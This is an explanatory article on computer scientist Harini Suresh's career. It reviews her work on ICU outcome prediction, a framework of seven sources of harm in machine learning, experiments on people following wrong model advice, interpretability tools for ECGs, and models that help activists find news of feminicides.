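# Harini Suresh: career and research from MIT to Brown University

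## Studies at MIT and early work on intensive care data, to 2018

Harini Suresh is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning systems harm people, and how the people they affect can help build and govern them. She is an assistant professor at Brown University, where she leads the Data in Society Collective (DISCO Lab). According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the lab develops methods and systems for AI that communities control.

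Suresh began in clinical machine learning, which uses hospital data to predict what will happen to patients. She later added three other fields, roughly in the following order. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a system's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design for that use. Participatory machine learning involves the people who will use a system, or live with its results, in building and governing it.

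A machine learning (ML) model is a program that learns patterns from past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Developers fit the model to one part of the data, called the training data. They hold back another part, the test data, to measure how well the model predicts cases it was not fitted to, which helps them tell whether it has learned general patterns or memorized the training data.

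Clinical researchers often score such predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For predictions of death, this is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Accuracy would be misleading here because where 7% of patients die, a program that always predicts survival is right 93% of the time.

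### From biology to computer science

Suresh came to MIT to study biology. In an April 2018 interview with MIT News, *Building AI systems that make fair decisions*, she recalled that she changed her plans when she took her first computer science class and saw what computation could do for biology and medicine. Toward the end of her degree, she began research with Peter Szolovits, a professor of computer science at MIT. *Peter Szolovits' Students* lists the theses he has supervised since 1974. Several early ones are about expert systems, programs that reason from medical knowledge entered by hand. By 2017, many are about learning from hospital records.

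Suresh earned a bachelor's degree in 2016 and a Master of Engineering in 2017. Between the two degrees, from January 30 to February 3, 2017, she and Nick Locascio taught an MIT class on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. According to MIT 6.S191's *Course Description*, students heard lectures, wrote code in daily labs and ended with one-minute pitches for their own projects. The class was meant to make the field less intimidating to newcomers. Suresh told MIT News that machine learning's reputation as a subject only for experts scares people away and leaves a rather uniform group of experts.

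### Predicting treatments in intensive care

Suresh (2017), in *Clinical event prediction and understanding with deep neural networks*, a master's thesis supervised by Szolovits, tried to predict which treatments a patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) would need some hours later. Much earlier work had predicted death. When the team presented a conference paper on the work in August 2017, Suresh said in MIT News' *Using machine learning to improve patient care* that predicting a patient's need for a ventilator gives doctors something to act on.

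The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of electronic health records (a hospital's digital records of measurements, tests, treatments and notes). It covers more than 58,000 admissions of about 38,600 adults to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. For *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) used each patient's first ICU stay if it lasted between 12 and 240 hours, for a total of 34,148 stays. For every hour, they combined 29 vital signs and laboratory values, five fixed facts such as age and gender, and a summary of the clinical notes as a mixture of 50 topics, or sets of words that tend to occur together.

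They then slid a window along each record, which produced 1,154,101 examples. In each example, the model received six hours of data, skipped the next six, and predicted what would happen in the four hours after that. The gap was meant to give staff time to plan. For ventilators, breathing support without a tube, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the model predicted whether the treatment would start, stop, continue, or stay off. For two kinds of rapid fluid infusion, colloid and crystalloid boluses, it predicted only whether one would start.

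The team compared two kinds of neural network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the record hour by hour and carries forward an internal state, dropping some old information and adding new information at each step. A convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over three, four or five hours at a time to detect short trends. The baseline was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

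The way the measurements were represented turned out to matter more than the choice of network. Hospital data have many missing values, which researchers usually fill in with the last measurement or an average. Suresh and colleagues also tried a representation they called "physiological words". They converted each measurement *x* to *z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation, rounded *z* to a whole number between −4 and 4, and gave each whole number its own column. A glucose reading two standard deviations below the mean puts a 1 in the column "glucose −2" and a 0 in the other glucose columns. If nobody measured glucose that hour, all the glucose columns hold 0, which marks the value as missing.

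These are the AUCs for predicting that a treatment will start:

| Treatment | Share of windows with a start | Logistic regression | CNN | LSTM, raw values | LSTM, "words" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 2.4% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Vasopressors | 0.8% | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Colloid bolus | 0.3% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
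| Crystalloid bolus | 2.2% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On raw values, the LSTM barely beat logistic regression for ventilators and did worse than it for colloid boluses. The new coding raised the LSTM's scores on these two tasks, which had the fewest positive examples, from 0.61 to 0.75 and from 0.52 to 0.72. Suresh and colleagues suggested that rounding smooths away small fluctuations (heart rates of 87 and 89 will probably become the same word) and that explicitly marking missing data helps. Both explanations are plausible, but the team gave logistic regression only the raw values, so it is unclear how much of the 0.75 came from the network and how much from the coding.

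The comparison with earlier work is also mixed. The best previous AUCs for predicting ventilator onset in a general ICU population were 0.67 with a four-hour gap and 0.66 with an eight-hour gap, so 0.75 with a six-hour gap is a clear advance. For vasopressors, the earlier figures were 0.78 and 0.74, and the new result of 0.77 falls between them. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor outside the project, told MIT News that the team had predicted the start and end of treatments "with high accuracy". That is fair for the end of treatment, where the AUCs were 0.90 or above for ventilators and vasopressors, but generous for the start of ventilation. When only one window in 200 contains a start, a rule that catches 70% of starts and flags a third of all other windows, roughly what an AUC of 0.75 permits, produces about one correct alarm in a hundred.

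To see which features the LSTM was using, the team borrowed a method from image recognition called occlusion, in which researchers blank out part of a picture and watch how the prediction changes. They replaced one feature at a time with random noise and measured how far the AUC fell. For ventilators, the largest falls came from blood pH, sodium, lactate, hemoglobin and potassium, all standard signs of whether a patient is stable. For the less invasive treatments, the topics drawn from the notes mattered more than the measurements. If two features carry the same information, this method can make both look unimportant, because replacing either one alone changes little.

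Suresh and colleagues thought the weight given to notes might mean that milder treatments leave more to the clinician's discretion. The content of the notes therefore matters. They list one topic that helped predict ventilation as "assessments of patient responsiveness", but its most probable words include "pain", "morphine" and "dilaudid", an opioid painkiller.

### The meeting about pain

As this project was winding up, the research group held a meeting about predicting pain management from doctors' notes. Suresh later told Brown's computer science department that someone at the meeting warned that people often perceive women and racial minorities to be in less pain than they are, and that the notes probably reflected this. Suresh knew this was true but had not "connected the dots" to her own work. She says she decided at that meeting to put fairness and social impact at the center of her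 research.

The warning applies to any model that, like the 2017 system, learns from what clinicians did rather than what patients needed. If staff gave some patients too little treatment, an accurate model would predict too little treatment for similar patients and still have an excellent AUC. Suresh and colleagues listed how many patients were women, Black or Hispanic but reported no AUCs for those groups, so readers could not tell from the paper whether the model had this problem.

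In *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018) compared 1,214 Black and 9,987 white patients in MIMIC-III whose hospital stay ended in death, hospice or a skilled nursing facility. Among patients on ventilators, the median time was 832 minutes longer for Black patients than for white patients. Black patients also spent longer on vasopressors, but that difference could have been due to chance. The team suspected that mistrust between patients and staff played a role, since families who doubt a doctor's motives may resist a move to comfort care. They trained a model to predict notes of "noncompliance" from records of restraint, pain, agitation and communication, and used its output as a mistrust score. When they split patients by this score instead of race, the ventilator gap grew to 2,580 minutes.

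Boag and colleagues took the larger gap as a hint that mistrust contributes to the racial gap. This is weak evidence, because a long time on a ventilator may itself raise the score. The most heavily weighted factor in the score is whether the patient is alert, and people on ventilators are often sedated. "Noncompliance" is also a clinician's judgment of a patient, open to the same doubt as a clinician's note about pain.

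### One model for different kinds of patient

Suresh began a PhD in 2017 with John Guttag, an MIT professor of computer science. *Data-Driven Inference Group*, MIT CSAIL's profile of Guttag's lab, describes work on machine learning and computer vision for medicine, finance and sports, but mainly for medicine, where the lab works on predicting adverse events, matching patients to therapies, and noninvasive monitoring. Guttag remained her adviser through her 2023 dissertation.

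Suresh then worked with Guttag and Jen Gong, another doctoral student, on how to model ICU patients who differ greatly from one another. In MIMIC-III, 2.0% of patients in cardiac surgery recovery died or had an order limiting their care, compared with 9.8% in the medical ICU. A single model for everyone may serve some patients badly, which an overall score can hide, but a separate model for each group has too few cases to learn from. *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (Suresh, Gong and Guttag, 2018) proposed a two-step compromise.

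The first step finds the groups using an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild the original, so the compressed version has to keep the most important information. Suresh, Szolovits and Ghassemi had already tried the technique on ICU records in *The Use of Autoencoders for Discovering Patient Phenotypes* (2017). In the new work, an LSTM autoencoder reduced the data from each patient's first 24 hours to 100 numbers, and a clustering method used those numbers to sort the patients into three groups that no doctor had defined in advance.

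In the second step, each group becomes a "task" in a multi-task model. All patients' records train one shared LSTM layer, but each group has its own final layers, trained only on that group's cases. The model uses the first 24 hours of data to predict death in the hospital, or an order to limit care, from hour 36 onward.

| Group | Patients | With the outcome | AUC, single model | AUC, multi-task model |
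|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,862 | 3.4% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 6,434 | 1.7% | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 14,390 | 12.4% | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Average of the three | | | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| All patients pooled | 32,686 | 7.0% | 0.852 | 0.858 |

The single model had an AUC of 0.852 for all patients together but no more than 0.814 in any group. The pooled score is higher because it also compares patients from different groups. With these group sizes, such comparisons make up about 60% of all pairs of a patient who died and one who survived. Many are easy to rank, because almost half of all pairs match a death in high-risk group 2 with a survivor from a safer group. A rule that ranked patients only by group, with group 2 at highest risk, then group 0, then group 1, would have a pooled AUC of about 0.69. Within each group its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, so it would not help a doctor decide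 which of two similar patients to watch more closely.

The pooled figure therefore partly measures how well a model separates sicker kinds of patient from healthier ones. Similar patients are harder for any model to tell apart, so the gap does not prove that the single model was poorly suited to any group, but it shows why Suresh and colleagues wanted scores for each group as well as the total.

Multi-task learning raised the average AUC slightly, from 0.809 to 0.823. With separate thresholds set to identify 80% of deaths in each group, the share of flagged patients who later died or had their care limited rose from 15.9% to 17.2% on average. With one common threshold for all patients, it fell from 23.1% to 22.8%, so a hospital would have to set a cutoff for each group to benefit. The discovered groups were no better than obvious ones, such as the care unit that first admitted the patient,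 so the case for clustering is strongest where no such labels exist. Using care units as the tasks raised the average AUC across units from 0.842 to 0.857, and the pooled AUC to 0.866.

With 48 hours of data and a prediction starting at hour 72, the multi-task model lost its advantage. The average AUC across the two patient groups found in that setting was 0.834 for the single model and 0.833 for the multi-task model, and the pooled AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.861. The team's explanation is that staff run many routine tests on the first day and fewer on the second, which leaves the autoencoder with mostly missing values. ICU prediction has since moved toward large pretrained models. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) adapted one to 18 tasks, including predicting death and the need for treatments.

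In the April 2018 interview with MIT News, Suresh described two ways a model can fail a group of people. There may be too little data about them, or the data may record biased treatment. She gave the example that women tend to receive less treatment for pain. Sharing data across groups addresses the shortage but not the bias. If the notes understate some patients' pain, a model with a special layer for those patients will only reproduce the understatement more exactly. Suresh was also wary of reducing fairness to "a simple equation". Her next project with Guttag, a framework of the sources of harm in ML, covered sources well beyond the training data.

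## Sources of harm and trust in model advice, 2018 to 2021

In the same 2018 interview, Suresh told MIT News that the definition of "fair" varies, and that it was hard to keep such broad questions in mind while defining a problem small enough to work on. In her best-known paper, she and Guttag leave the definition of fairness open and sort the ways an ML system can harm people by the step of the ML life cycle where the harm starts. These steps range from choosing a problem and collecting data to building, testing and using the model.

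*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows Solon Barocas and colleagues in distinguishing two kinds of harm. A system does allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans, from some people. It does representational harm when it stigmatizes or stereotypes a group, as a language model can. Allocative harm gets more attention because it is easier to measure.

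Suresh and Guttag were reacting to a common explanation for both kinds, that "data is biased". They thought this explanation treated a dataset as a fixed object, hid the human choices behind the dataset, and drew attention away from problems unrelated to the data.

### From five sources to seven

Suresh and Guttag posted the first version of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* in January 2019, under an earlier title containing the phrase "unintended consequences". That version listed five sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias. A version from early 2020 added deployment bias, which extended the framework to how people use the finished model. The final version appeared in 2021 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. It added learning bias, based on work by Sara Hooker, to cover harm from how developers train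 a model.

The examples below are Suresh and Guttag's.

| Source | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Before data collection | Accurate data reflect a world that leads the model to harmful results | Numerical representations of words, learned from news and web pages, link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | Choosing and sampling a population | The data include too few cases from some group | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
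| Measurement bias | Choosing and measuring inputs and labels | A measurable stand-in is a poor match for what developers want to know | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | Designing the model | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | General language software can mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in tweets by young people in Chicago |
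| Learning bias | Training the model | A modeling choice widens gaps in performance | Making a model more compact can hurt it most on rare kinds of cases |
| Evaluation bias | Testing the model | The test data do not resemble the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women make up 4.4% of one set of test faces, so errors on them barely lower a system's score |
| Deployment bias | Using the model | People use the model for something other than its intended purpose | Judges use a prediction of future crime to help decide the length of a sentence |

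Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap. Historical and measurement bias are especially easy to confuse, and which one applies depends on what developers claim their model predicts. Arrest records, for example, may be an accurate record of arrests but a poor record of crime. A model trained on them has historical bias if developers say it predicts arrests, because it correctly reproduces unequal policing, but measurement bias if they say it predicts crime.

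A stand-in can fail because it is too simple, as when a college measures students' success only by their grades. It can also fail because people measure some groups differently from others. If managers monitor one factory more closely than another, they will find more errors there, which may lead them to monitor it even more. In medicine, "diagnosed with a condition" often stands in for "has the condition", although doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups than in others. The notes about pain that changed the direction of Suresh's research had this problem.

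Researchers can sometimes test whether a measure is misleading. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, describe how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a system that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health care costs. Obermeyer's team compared costs with other signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, and found that the relationship differed between Black and white patients, which made cost a misleading measure of need.

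### Why more data fixes one model and not another

Suresh and Guttag explain the value of these distinctions with two invented cases. A medical researcher finds that her model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She suspects that the training data has too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then works better for women. Her co-worker trains a model on people's ratings of earlier job candidates to predict from résumés how suitable new candidates are. The model rarely recommends women, and adding many more examples of women does not change this.

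The heart attack model had representation bias, and more data supplied the missing examples. More data did not help with the hiring model's measurement bias, because the labels were human ratings that undervalued women and every added example was labeled the same way.

The formal version of the framework expresses this as a chain of functions. Let *X* and *Y* be what the developers would ideally know, such as a candidate's real abilities and true suitability. A sampling function *s* selects some people from the target population. Two more functions, *r* and *t*, replace *X* and *Y* with measurable stand-ins *X′* and *Y′*, such as a résumé and a rating. Training produces a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*, although the developers wanted one that predicts *Y* from *X*. A function *k* scores *f* on test data. Finally, *h* turns the model's output for a new person, along with any outside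 information, into a decision *d*:

population → (*s*) → sample → (*r*, *t*) → stand-ins → (training) → *f* → (*h*) → *d*

A remedy has to change the faulty part of the chain. The hiring team changed *s* when the fault was in *t*, so the new candidates' ratings were distorted in the same way as the old ones'. Better rating procedures might have helped.

Suresh and Guttag add that anyone who fixes *s* assumes that *r* and *t* are sound. This applies to their heart attack case. If doctors at the hospital failed to recognize some women's heart attacks, the records would label those women as healthy. The test data would contain the same mistakes, so the model could appear to improve while still missing the patients the doctors missed.

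The advice on historical bias changed between versions. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag placed historical bias in *r* and *t*, together with measurement bias, and expected changes to *s* to do little. By 2021 they placed it in the distribution of *X* and *Y* themselves. They still thought collecting more of the same data would fail, but suggested that developers could over- or under-sample some cases so that the training data no longer reflect the world as it is.

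For aggregation bias, Suresh and Guttag recommend models that treat groups differently, and cite Suresh's 2018 multi-task paper as an example. A model that ignores group membership will probably not help, because the same input means different things in different groups. For evaluation bias, developers can change the test data or report more detailed scores, but they must also decide which errors matter. In predictive policing, the police may want to miss as few high-risk people as possible, while residents may care more about how many people the system wrongly flags.

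Deployment bias is harder to fix because *h* usually belongs to an institution or a human decision-maker that developers do not control. Suresh and Guttag suggest interpretable models and interfaces that show how uncertain a prediction is.

### Use and criticism

Other researchers soon adopted the framework's vocabulary. *Bias in Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, quoted its definition of historical bias. Suresh and Guttag also presented the framework as a case study, which The Living Library excerpted in *Understanding Potential Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. They approved Axbom's *Diagram*, which redraws their chart for teaching. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on safety engineering for ML systems, cites the framework.

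Hellström and colleagues called their survey complementary to the framework, but it covers more kinds of bias and pays more attention to how they are connected. One of their additions is "inherited bias", which arises when one model learns from another's output. If a smile detector works badly for some age groups, any model that uses its results will inherit the errors. Suresh and Guttag's 2021 paper gives a general way to handle such additions, by fitting terms from other lists into their framework according to the stage where the problem arises. For example, they classify data labelers' prejudices as measurement bias, a category that also fits the faulty smile detector.

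Suresh and Guttag's own terms can also cause confusion. They use "learning bias" for a source of harm, but a year earlier Hellström and colleagues had given it as another name for inductive bias, the preference for some patterns over others that a learning method needs in order to generalize. One of Suresh and Guttag's aims was to avoid overloaded terms, but they admit that "bias" itself is overloaded and say they kept it mainly because of precedent.

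Later lists are longer. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, cover more than forty potential sources of bias. *LAAF* (2026) sorts the harms of large language models by life-cycle stage and includes exploitative labeling work, environmental damage and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a model's input text. These three harms do not clearly fit any of the seven sources, which mostly concern why a system treats some people worse than others.

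Black and colleagues agree that developers should look for the causes of unfairness along the pipeline, but argue that knowing this is not enough in practice. As evidence, they describe a graduate class of 37 students who had all taken at least one ML course. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, then had 30 minutes in small teams to discuss an application and write down a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

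Many students struggled to connect the three. A team studying child welfare blamed harm to Black families on software that offered only three racial categories, although Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for this to cause the harm. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, much like the manager with the hiring model. All the students heard the same lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether it helped them. The exercise also tested the general idea of tracing harm through the pipeline, not the seven categories specifically. Still, it suggests that a lecture and a good diagram may achieve little.

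The difficulty has legal consequences. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to an investigation of racial discrimination in its lending model. The investigators tried many combinations of input features and found a less discriminatory model, but Upstart had updated its own model by the time they finished. Black and colleagues think tools for locating the source of a disparity might have sped up the search.

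Suresh and Guttag left out a table or checklist of remedies because they did not want to imply that a complete set of solutions exists. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves developers without the practical help that Black and colleagues found missing. Black's team proposed "pipeline cards" as a first attempt to guide developers through the choices at each stage.

### Ordinary people and wrong advice

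Deployment bias depends partly on how people respond to a model's output, and Suresh helped run two experiments on this. In the first, reported in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Suresh, Lao and Liccardi recruited 175 adults through mailing lists, Reddit and Facebook. Participants answered 22 questions on mathematics, logic and machine learning, and then did two kinds of image task. In one, they had to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and in the other, they had to say which of two photographs showed more people.

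Each participant worked under four conditions: without advice, with a model's recommendation, with a recommendation and optional videos about the model, and with a recommendation and mandatory videos. The videos covered the model's design, training data, past accuracy and output for that question. All the recommendations came from real models, but the team chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

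| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct answers with correct advice | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Correct answers with wrong advice | 21.9% | 35.4% |

People who would usually have judged the crowds correctly therefore gave the wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time when a model's advice was wrong. They rejected wrong advice somewhat more often when it came with a warning sign, such as a blurry photograph or very low probabilities from the model. In the animal task, they rejected 28.4% of these recommendations, compared with 15.4% of wrong recommendations that looked normal.

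The videos did not help people catch errors. Participants who had to watch them followed the advice more often than those who saw only a recommendation, by 8 percentage points in the crowd task and 3.7 in the animal task, though the smaller difference could have been due to chance. The 19 participants who scored highest on ML resisted wrong advice better than most others, but still usually followed it. Skill in mathematics and logic also seemed to help people with a middling knowledge of ML cope better with wrong advice after watching the required videos.

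These results show that people are bad at spotting a model's mistakes, but not that they were foolish to listen to it. When the team tested the two models on larger sets of images, both were right at least 72% of the time on every type of question. If 72% of the recommendations had been right and people had reacted in the same way, they would have answered about 71% of the animal questions and 75% of the crowd questions correctly, more than they did without advice. The study was online, with nothing at stake and no reward for correct answers, so people may have had little reason to question the model.

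### Physicians and wrong advice

For the second experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but the experiment also varied their stated source. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

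Radiologists, unlike the other physicians, rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. But the stated source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so what doctors say about a tool may not reliably indicate how much they rely on it.

The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% accepted both, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians. Radiologists thus rejected wrong advice about half the time, and the other physicians about 38% of the time. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that doctors often overlook.

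Unlike *Misplaced Trust*, this experiment had no condition without advice. Some physicians would have misread the harder X-rays on their own, so the 40-point gap overstates how many errors the advice caused. The scoring could also overstate physicians' accuracy, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician then proposed another wrong one. Eight cases in an online survey are also a small sample of medical practice, and the participants were relatively inexperienced, averaging six years in practice.

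Gaube and colleagues suggested giving advice only when a physician asks for it, since doctors usually consult a colleague after forming a first impression. They also suggested showing how confident the system is, because physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses and might respond to a signal of doubt. *Misplaced Trust* gives some reason for caution about the second idea. When participants watched a video showing that the model was very unsure about an animal, those stronger in mathematics tended to reject the wrong advice more often, while those weaker in mathematics tended to accept it more often, though most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

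Evidence from clinics is mixed. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a 2026 review of trials with kidney patients, found that clinicians' adherence to decision support ranged from 17% to 74%. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, a 2026 evaluation in Kenya, found high use of a system whose recommendations were correct 75% of the time and partly correct 15% of the time.

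## Tools for users and work with activists, 2020 to 2023

The experiments with wrong advice had not shown what would help people notice a model's mistakes. Suresh studied that question with Arvind Satyanarayan, an MIT computer scientist who works on data visualization and became her co-adviser alongside Guttag. Catherine D'Ignazio, a professor in MIT's urban planning department and co-author of *Data Feminism*, joined them on the thesis committee.

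In her dissertation, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, Suresh (2023) describes what she learned from the two newcomers. Satyanarayan, who engaged with literature well outside computer science, taught her a lot about doing and communicating interdisciplinary work. D'Ignazio taught her how to sustain partnerships and ground technical work in justice and equity. Working with all three professors made her a member of three labs: the Clinical and Applied Machine Learning group, the Visualization Group and the Data + Feminism Lab.

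### Who needs an explanation

Interpretability researchers try to show people how a model reaches its predictions. Many of their methods have no stated user and in practice help mainly developers. Earlier researchers sorted users by expertise ("novice", "expert") or role ("builder", "consumer"). But a doctor and a patient are both consumers of a diagnostic model, and they need different explanations.

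In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh, Gomez and colleagues proposed describing stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses or is affected by an ML system, by what they know. Formal knowledge comes from theory and long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience and culture. Each can concern machine learning, the domain of the data (such as medicine), or the milieu, which is the physical and social setting around the system. The team then coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two people reading each, and counted how many mentioned people with each kind of knowledge.

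| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Mathematics of training a model (15) | Familiarity with ML toolkits (23) | Tricks of the trade (2) |
| Data domain | Theory of symptoms and treatments (19) | Working skills of clinicians or auditors (17) | Memories of similar events (12) |
| Milieu | Theories of redlining or mass incarceration (4) | Everyday use of virtual assistants (10) | Values and lived experience (13) |

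The framework treats people's needs separately from their knowledge and divides those needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The second has seven objectives, such as improving a model, justifying a decision or contesting one. The third has five tasks that people can carry out directly. One task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction and a patient contesting it both need to judge whether it is reliable.

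Of the 58 papers, 21 discussed improving a model and 21 discussed justifying decisions, with some papers discussing both. Only seven discussed contesting a decision and six discussed finding out how one's data is used, and most of those made a legal case for the need without building anything to meet it. The team had excluded papers that introduced a technique without considering its users, so these two needs may be even more neglected in the field as a whole. The team also left out one need, persuading the user, because companies impose it on stakeholders, who do not seek it.

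### Showing doctors similar heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface that Suresh built with Katie Lewis, Guttag and Satyanarayan for people who know medicine but not machine learning. The underlying model, a convolutional network, classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. It classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but 89.3% of the data were normal beats. Its accuracy was only about 70% for two rare kinds, supraventricular ectopic and fusion beats.

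The network's last hidden layer represents each beat as 32 numbers. For a new beat, the interface finds the 50 training beats with the closest numbers, counts how many belong to each class and overlays their traces. If 30 are supraventricular and 20 are normal, a physician can compare the two groups to look for differences. An editing tool also lets the physician amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the beat and see how the 50 neighbors change. The team chose these four operations with a cardiologist.

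Eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students tried three interfaces by video call, thinking aloud as they worked. The baseline showed the predicted class with its probability and highlighted the parts of the beat that most influenced the prediction. The other two interfaces showed similar beats, one with the editor and one without. Each interface came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the model misclassified.

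| | Highlighted features | Similar beats | Similar beats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the baseline, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven leaned toward the right answer but changed their minds as they looked for features that would justify the model's prediction. Showing participants similar beats reduced this, though those who withheld agreement often wanted more information and had not reached a different diagnosis.

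The gap of 25 percentage points amounts to about 14 of 56 judgments, and the team reported no statistical test. Participants came from the researchers' own networks and saw single beats, whereas doctors normally read a strip of beats from several electrodes. The editor did not lower agreement with wrong predictions any further. It could also give false reassurance by confirming a doctor's mistaken expectation. One participant, who believed that ventricular beats are narrow, stretched one, saw its neighbors become more normal as expected, and felt surer of the model. Another participant correctly said that the textbook sign of a ventricular beat is a broad spike.

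Participants also failed to guess why some neighbors looked so unlike the beat in question. The training data had too few examples of the rare classes, a case of representation bias, which participants readily understood once the researchers explained it. The medical students had particular trouble thinking of edits to try, and often said they did not know enough. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* had suggested students as possible substitutes for doctors in such studies because both have formal medical knowledge, but here the students seem to have lacked the experience needed to use the editor.

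### Counting killings that governments miss

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Latin American feminists introduced the Spanish form of the word to include the state's part in this violence, through neglect or complicity. Eighteen countries have made feminicide a crime, but official records remain incomplete and hard to obtain, so activists compile their own. These records are a form of counterdata, which citizens or activists collect because official data are missing or inadequate.

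The Data + Feminism Lab, the activist project Feminicidio Uruguay and the Latin American Initiative for Open Data organize Data Against Feminicide, which supports activists who monitor feminicide. From 2020, they interviewed 31 monitoring organizations, most of which found cases by searching the news. The searches returned many stories about other violent events, and activists spent hours reading through them to find the few stories they needed.

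The project team and activists designed an email service to reduce that reading. Each group chooses search terms and news sources. Media Cloud, an open platform that collects online news, supplies matching articles, and a model estimates the probability that each one is relevant. Each day, the service emails the group the articles that score above a threshold, normally 0.75. D'Ignazio and colleagues write that the service also groups stories about the same incident.

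The first models used logistic regression on 399 English articles, labeled together with the group Women Count USA, and 424 Spanish articles, labeled together with the group Feminicidio Uruguay. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, they classified 84.8% of the English articles and 81.6% of the Spanish articles correctly. Seven groups in the United States, Uruguay and Argentina tried the service for two months in spring 2021.

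The four American groups used the same English model but judged it very differently. Women Count USA, which records all feminicides in the country, found the results relevant and useful. Black Femicide US, which records killings of Black women, found about four in ten articles relevant. Both groups kept using the service. The other two received almost nothing they could use. One was the Sovereign Bodies Institute (SBI), which tracks missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people, a term for some Indigenous gender identities. An SBI activist wrote, "I'm actually spending more time than usual trawling through potential additions". The other was the African American Policy Forum (AAPF), which monitors police violence against Black women for its #SayHerName campaign.

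### Separate models for separate groups

In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022), Suresh, Movva and colleagues set out to build models for these two groups. They drew on intersectionality, the idea that systems of power such as racism and sexism interact, so that a Black woman's experience is more than the sum of the two. News about Indigenous victims was hard to find because articles often leave out that the victims were Indigenous, and many Indigenous newspapers publish as PDFs, which Media Cloud could not easily collect. Suresh later told Brown CS that the two groups' cases share social causes but "unfold quite differently".

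The team first asked each group for articles from its own database and used them as positive examples. It reused articles about ordinary feminicides and other crimes from the first dataset as negative examples. The resulting models found articles on the right subject, but not about the cases the groups were looking for. AAPF's model returned stories about police killing Black men or investigating someone else's crime. SBI's model returned general news about the movement for missing and murdered Indigenous women, such as the creation of a task force. The negative examples were too easy, because a model could separate them from the positives by recognizing police violence, without learning anything about the victim.

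For the next round, the team looked for articles that nearly met the criteria for relevance. It took articles on police killings of Black men from existing databases, including those of *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, and added articles that the previous models had misclassified. It also replaced the single label "relevant" with two labels. For AAPF, these were police violence and feminicide, and 249 of 742 articles had both. For SBI, they were Indigenous-related news and a murdered or missing woman, girl or two-spirit person, and 217 of 679 articles had both.

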